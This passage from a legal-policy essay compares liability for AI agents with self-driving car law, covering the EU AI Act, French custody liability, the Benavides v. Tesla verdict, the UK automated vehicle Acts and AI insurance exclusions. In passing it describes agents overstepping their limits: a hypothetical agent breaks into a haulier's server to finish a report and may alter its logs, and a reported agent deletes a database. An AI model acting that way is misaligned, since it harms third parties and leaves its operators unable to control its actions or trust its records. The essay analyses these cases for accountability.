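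### What remains against an operator

Claims based on an operator's fault now depend on national law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, so the haulier could usually rely on its own country's law. It would generally have to prove negligence without the help of an EU presumption.

The AI Act could help victims prove carelessness. Article 26 requires organizations that deploy high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't give victims a right to damages for a breach, but a national court could treat a breach as evidence of carelessness, and the logs might show what went wrong.

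German law might offer more. Section 823(2) of its Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaching a law intended to protect others, and can cover purely financial losses that an ordinary German negligence claim doesn't. Courts haven't settled whether Article 26 is such a law.

Article 26 is mostly theoretical for the haulier, because it covers only high-risk systems and an agent that compiles delivery prices isn't one. Even for high-risk systems, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a victim has to rely on the general duty to take care.

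Under Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people are liable without fault for damage done by things in their custody, and courts treat whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing as its custodian. A company that sets an agent's task and can stop it seems to fit this description, but French lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers intangible things such as software.

EU law probably allows a member state to go that far. In *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during an operation. French law made the hospital liable without fault, although it had not made the mattress. The EU's Court of Justice held that the old product liability directive permitted this, as long as the manufacturer could also be held liable. The case isn't a perfect precedent, because the boy was the hospital's own patient, whereas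 the haulier is a stranger to the retailer. But it suggests that a country could make operators pay victims first and then let them pursue the manufacturer.

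## Self-driving cars: a jury's percentages and a British law that makes insurers pay first

Britain already has a law that makes an insurer pay the victim first and recover the money afterwards, but it covers only self-driving cars. American states mostly leave such crashes to juries. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a death between a driver and Tesla, whose software was helping him drive.

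### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

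McGee supplied much of the evidence against himself. He accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for watching for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) also describes 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car, when Autopilot shut off because he wasn't paying attention. He often restored it by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered another.

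The strikeouts also counted against Tesla, because the company had recorded them without significantly limiting McGee's use of Autopilot. Tesla's owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake for them. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

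The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had location limits on Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. They pointed out that General Motors already limited where drivers could use its rival system. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash. It adds that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake when there is no hazard and be hit from behind.

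Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, since no car would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go. Judge Beth Bloom had rejected a version of this argument before the trial. She reasoned that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot. The jurors therefore had to decide how much of his carelessness Tesla had encouraged and should have guarded against.

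### What 33 percent was worth

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's own loss at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 |
| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
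| All compensation | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages | $200,000,000 | $200,000,000 |
| Total | $329,000,000 | $242,570,000 |

Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because Florida uses several liability for most claims of this kind. The state largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006. The Florida Supreme Court had already held, in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), that a jury can assign fault to someone who isn't a defendant. McGee had settled separately and wasn't on trial, but his share of the fault still reduced what Tesla owed.

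That share was worth $86,430,000. Under full joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected it from Tesla, less whatever McGee had already paid. In Florida, they received only his settlement for it. Few drivers could pay $86 million, and Florida didn't require most car owners to insure against injuring other people. The victims therefore probably bore most of the loss that the jury had assigned to McGee.

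If upheld, the punitive damages would more than make up the difference. They punish Tesla for its own conduct, so McGee's fault didn't reduce them. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, or $127,710,000, and that the US Constitution allows no more than the compensation itself. Industrial Equipment News' *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million* reports that the two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement to limit punitive damages to three times compensation. The plaintiffs think that limit applies to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million.

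Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. After the verdict, it asked Bloom for a new trial or a smaller award. She upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged that court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

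### An agent with nobody in the driver's seat

The jury assigned about two-thirds of the blame to McGee, the car's operator, and one-third to Tesla, its developer. It did not explain how it reached those percentages, and they bind nobody else. Another jury could have heard the same evidence and divided the blame equally, so the verdict does not provide a rule of thumb for dividing blame between an AI agent's operator and its developer.

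More importantly, much of the case against McGee was that he had failed to supervise. He was sitting in the car and had agreed to watch the road. At 62 miles per hour, a view of 1,000 feet gave him about 11 seconds to react. If the retailer's agent works overnight with nobody watching, no one has failed in that way.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, made a similar point about cars in a podcast whose transcript Tesla filed with the court. She said drivers had been the scapegoat, but once cars really drive themselves, "there's no scapegoat" and the manufacturer is responsible for everything.

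That goes too far for agents, because McGee's 67 percent wouldn't simply pass to the developer. Someone at the retailer decided to let the agent run unattended and chose what it could access, and a jury could find that decision careless. The developer's share would rise if it had advertised the agent for unattended work, and the retailer's share would rise if the developer's instructions called for a person to approve each login and the retailer turned that step off.

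Some agents do have a supervisor, at least nominally. An employee who approves every command by reflex might resemble McGee with his strikeouts, and a developer with records of that habit might resemble Tesla. But the employee may have less chance to prevent harm than a driver, who can brake if he looks up in time. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database with a single command. A jury shouldn't put most of the blame on a supervisor who had no realistic chance to stop the agent.

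### The British rule

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* spares victims much of this argument. Its liability rules took effect on April 21, 2021. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective.

The official notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explain that British motor insurance has long aimed to compensate crash victims quickly and fairly. That system relied on a driver who could be at fault. When a car drives itself, there may be no such driver, and without the Act, the victim might have to take a manufacturer to court.

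Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and causes £100,000 of injury. The claim would go through these steps:

1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer and proves that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident.
2. If the cyclist was also at fault, perhaps for riding at night without lights, the court reduces the award as it would in a negligence case. A 25 percent reduction leaves £75,000.
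3. Once a judgment or settlement has fixed that sum, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. It normally has two years to sue.
4. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers' premiums.

The person in charge of the car has less protection. They can't claim from the insurer for their own injuries if the accident was wholly due to their mistake in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate, for example in heavy snow.

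The rules on software also treat the owner and the cyclist differently. Suppose the accident happened as a direct result of the owner altering the car's software in a way the policy prohibits, or not installing an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The policy can exclude or limit payment for the owner's own injuries. The insurer must still pay the cyclist first, but it can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

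The Act wouldn't have applied to McGee's crash, because a car counts as driving itself only when nobody needs to monitor it. His victims would still have been better able to collect their full compensation in Britain. British drivers must carry unlimited insurance against injuring others, and English law would generally let the victims recover everything from McGee. His insurer would have had to pay and could then have sought a contribution from Tesla. However, English courts award far less than $129 million for such losses.

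The legal scholar James Goudkamp considers the Act by far the most significant British legal development on liability for automated vehicles. So far its importance is mostly theoretical, because it covers only vehicles on a government list that was still empty in 2025. Nobody knows yet how quickly insurers would pay or how often they would recover the money from manufacturers.

### What the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes

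The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the rule that insurers pay first. It mainly settles who answers to regulators and the criminal courts. A company that wants approval for a self-driving car will have to take responsibility for how the car drives. The government must set safety principles under which such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require an operator to name the person supervising its agent or acknowledge that nobody is supervising it.

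The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to use marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it takes effect. In June 2025 the government moved pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without safety drivers forward to spring 2026, and planned to have the full Act in force from the second half of 2027. Until the new approval system starts, the 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on the government's list.

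### Could insurers pay first for AI agents?

Under a similar rule, the haulier would have to prove only that the retailer's agent got into its server and did the damage. The retailer's insurer would pay, then argue with the software supplier and the developer about whose mistake it was.

The insurer would also be better placed than the retailer to recover the money. Under the British Act, anyone who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer in the same way. A cap in the retailer's contract with its supplier, like those PocketOS faced, would therefore not normally limit the insurer's claim, because the haulier never agreed to it. But like the haulier, the insurer would have to show that the supplier or developer was legally at fault, and courts might reject part of the claim as purely financial loss.

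Cars have several features that make the British system practical, and agents lack most of them.

| | Self-driving car in Britain | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number plate leads to the insurer | The trail may end at a rented server or a stolen account |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Usually voluntary |
| Evidence | The car is usually at the scene, often with sensor data | The operator usually holds the logs, and the agent may have altered them |
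| Typical damage | Injuries and damaged property | Lost data, repair costs and lost business |
| Pattern of losses | Mostly separate crashes | One flaw can affect thousands of companies at once |

The first obstacle to a similar scheme for agents is identification, since an injured party can't claim from an insurer it can't find. RubyGems would have had this problem after the attack of May 2026. Even with number plates, Britain needs the Motor Insurers' Bureau to compensate victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers. The Bureau is funded by a levy on insurers, which policyholders pay for through their premiums. A scheme for agents would need a similar fund, probably a larger one relative to the number of claims.

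Evidence can be hard to get even with cars. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills notes that the 2018 Act doesn't deal with recording or access to vehicle data, while Germany requires automated vehicles to carry black boxes that record whether the human or the system was in control. In the *Benavides* case, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. The judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, according to Electrek. When the insurer pays first, the victim can collect before the dispute over the software begins. The data is still needed, but the insurer can then pursue it, with more money and experience than most victims have.

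Copying the British definition of "driving itself" would also be risky. Many suppliers tell customers to review what their agents do, so an insurer could argue that the agent always needed monitoring and so the rule didn't apply. A law for agents should apply if the agent took the harmful action, even if someone was supposed to be watching.

Legislators would also have to cover more kinds of damage. The 2018 Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property, so it probably wouldn't cover the haulier's lost bookings and might not cover the cost of restoring the haulier's data.

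### Losses that are hard to price

Insurers can price car crashes because they have decades of records and because one crash rarely causes another across town. Neither is true of agents. Suppose 100,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $500,000 loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect about ten claims a year, costing $5 million in total, or $50 per company.

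Now suppose that the only danger is a single flaw in the model, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making every agent fail. The average cost is still $5 million a year, or $50 per company. But in the year the agents fail, the insurer owes $50 billion, far more than it has collected in premiums. The real risk lies somewhere between these cases, and nobody has enough experience of agents to know where.

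Insurers had begun to act on this worry by November 2025, when the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would rule out cover for the retailer's break-in and many other losses. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not one AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

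In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Because the exclusions are optional, two retailers running the same agent could have different cover. A company that buys an agent without rereading its policy may discover an exclusion only after someone makes a claim against the company.

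In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, were covering companies against claims over malfunctioning AI tools through a startup called Armilla. The policy pays if a tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's rate of correct answers falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. It suits the retailer's agent less well than a chatbot like Air Canada's, whose mistakes an insurer can count, because an agent that breaks into a server to finish its report may be performing its task better than expected.

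If the haulier has its own cyber insurance, its insurer can pay for the repairs and then claim the money back from the retailer in the haulier's name. Victims can therefore be paid before blame is divided, but only if they bought the right policy, and they pay the premiums for a risk that someone else created.

### Where compulsory insurance might start

Insurance exclusions are a serious problem for any presumption against operators, because a small retailer whose policy excludes the claim may be legally responsible but unable to pay. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if the law also stopped insurers from using exclusions against victims, as the British Act largely does. Insurers would then want a cap on each claim, and perhaps a government guarantee for disasters that hit thousands of companies at once. Without those protections, many would refuse to sell the cover, and small companies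 might be unable to use agents.

Hacking tests with reduced safeguards look like the best place to begin, and the case for strict liability is also strongest there. Regulators could require registration before each series of tests. The insurer could insist on a sealed environment, live monitoring and logs that the agent can't alter. If the laboratory ignored those conditions, the insurer would still pay the hacked company and then recover the money from the laboratory, as a British insurer can from a car owner who skipped a critical update.

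The case for compulsory insurance is weaker for an agent that compiles delivery prices. Such an agent probably causes serious harm much less often, and making every small business insure one could cost more than the harm it prevents. Legislators could reasonably wait for claims data before requiring insurance. Meanwhile, they could require operators to keep logs and make their agents traceable, since insurers will need both to set premiums.
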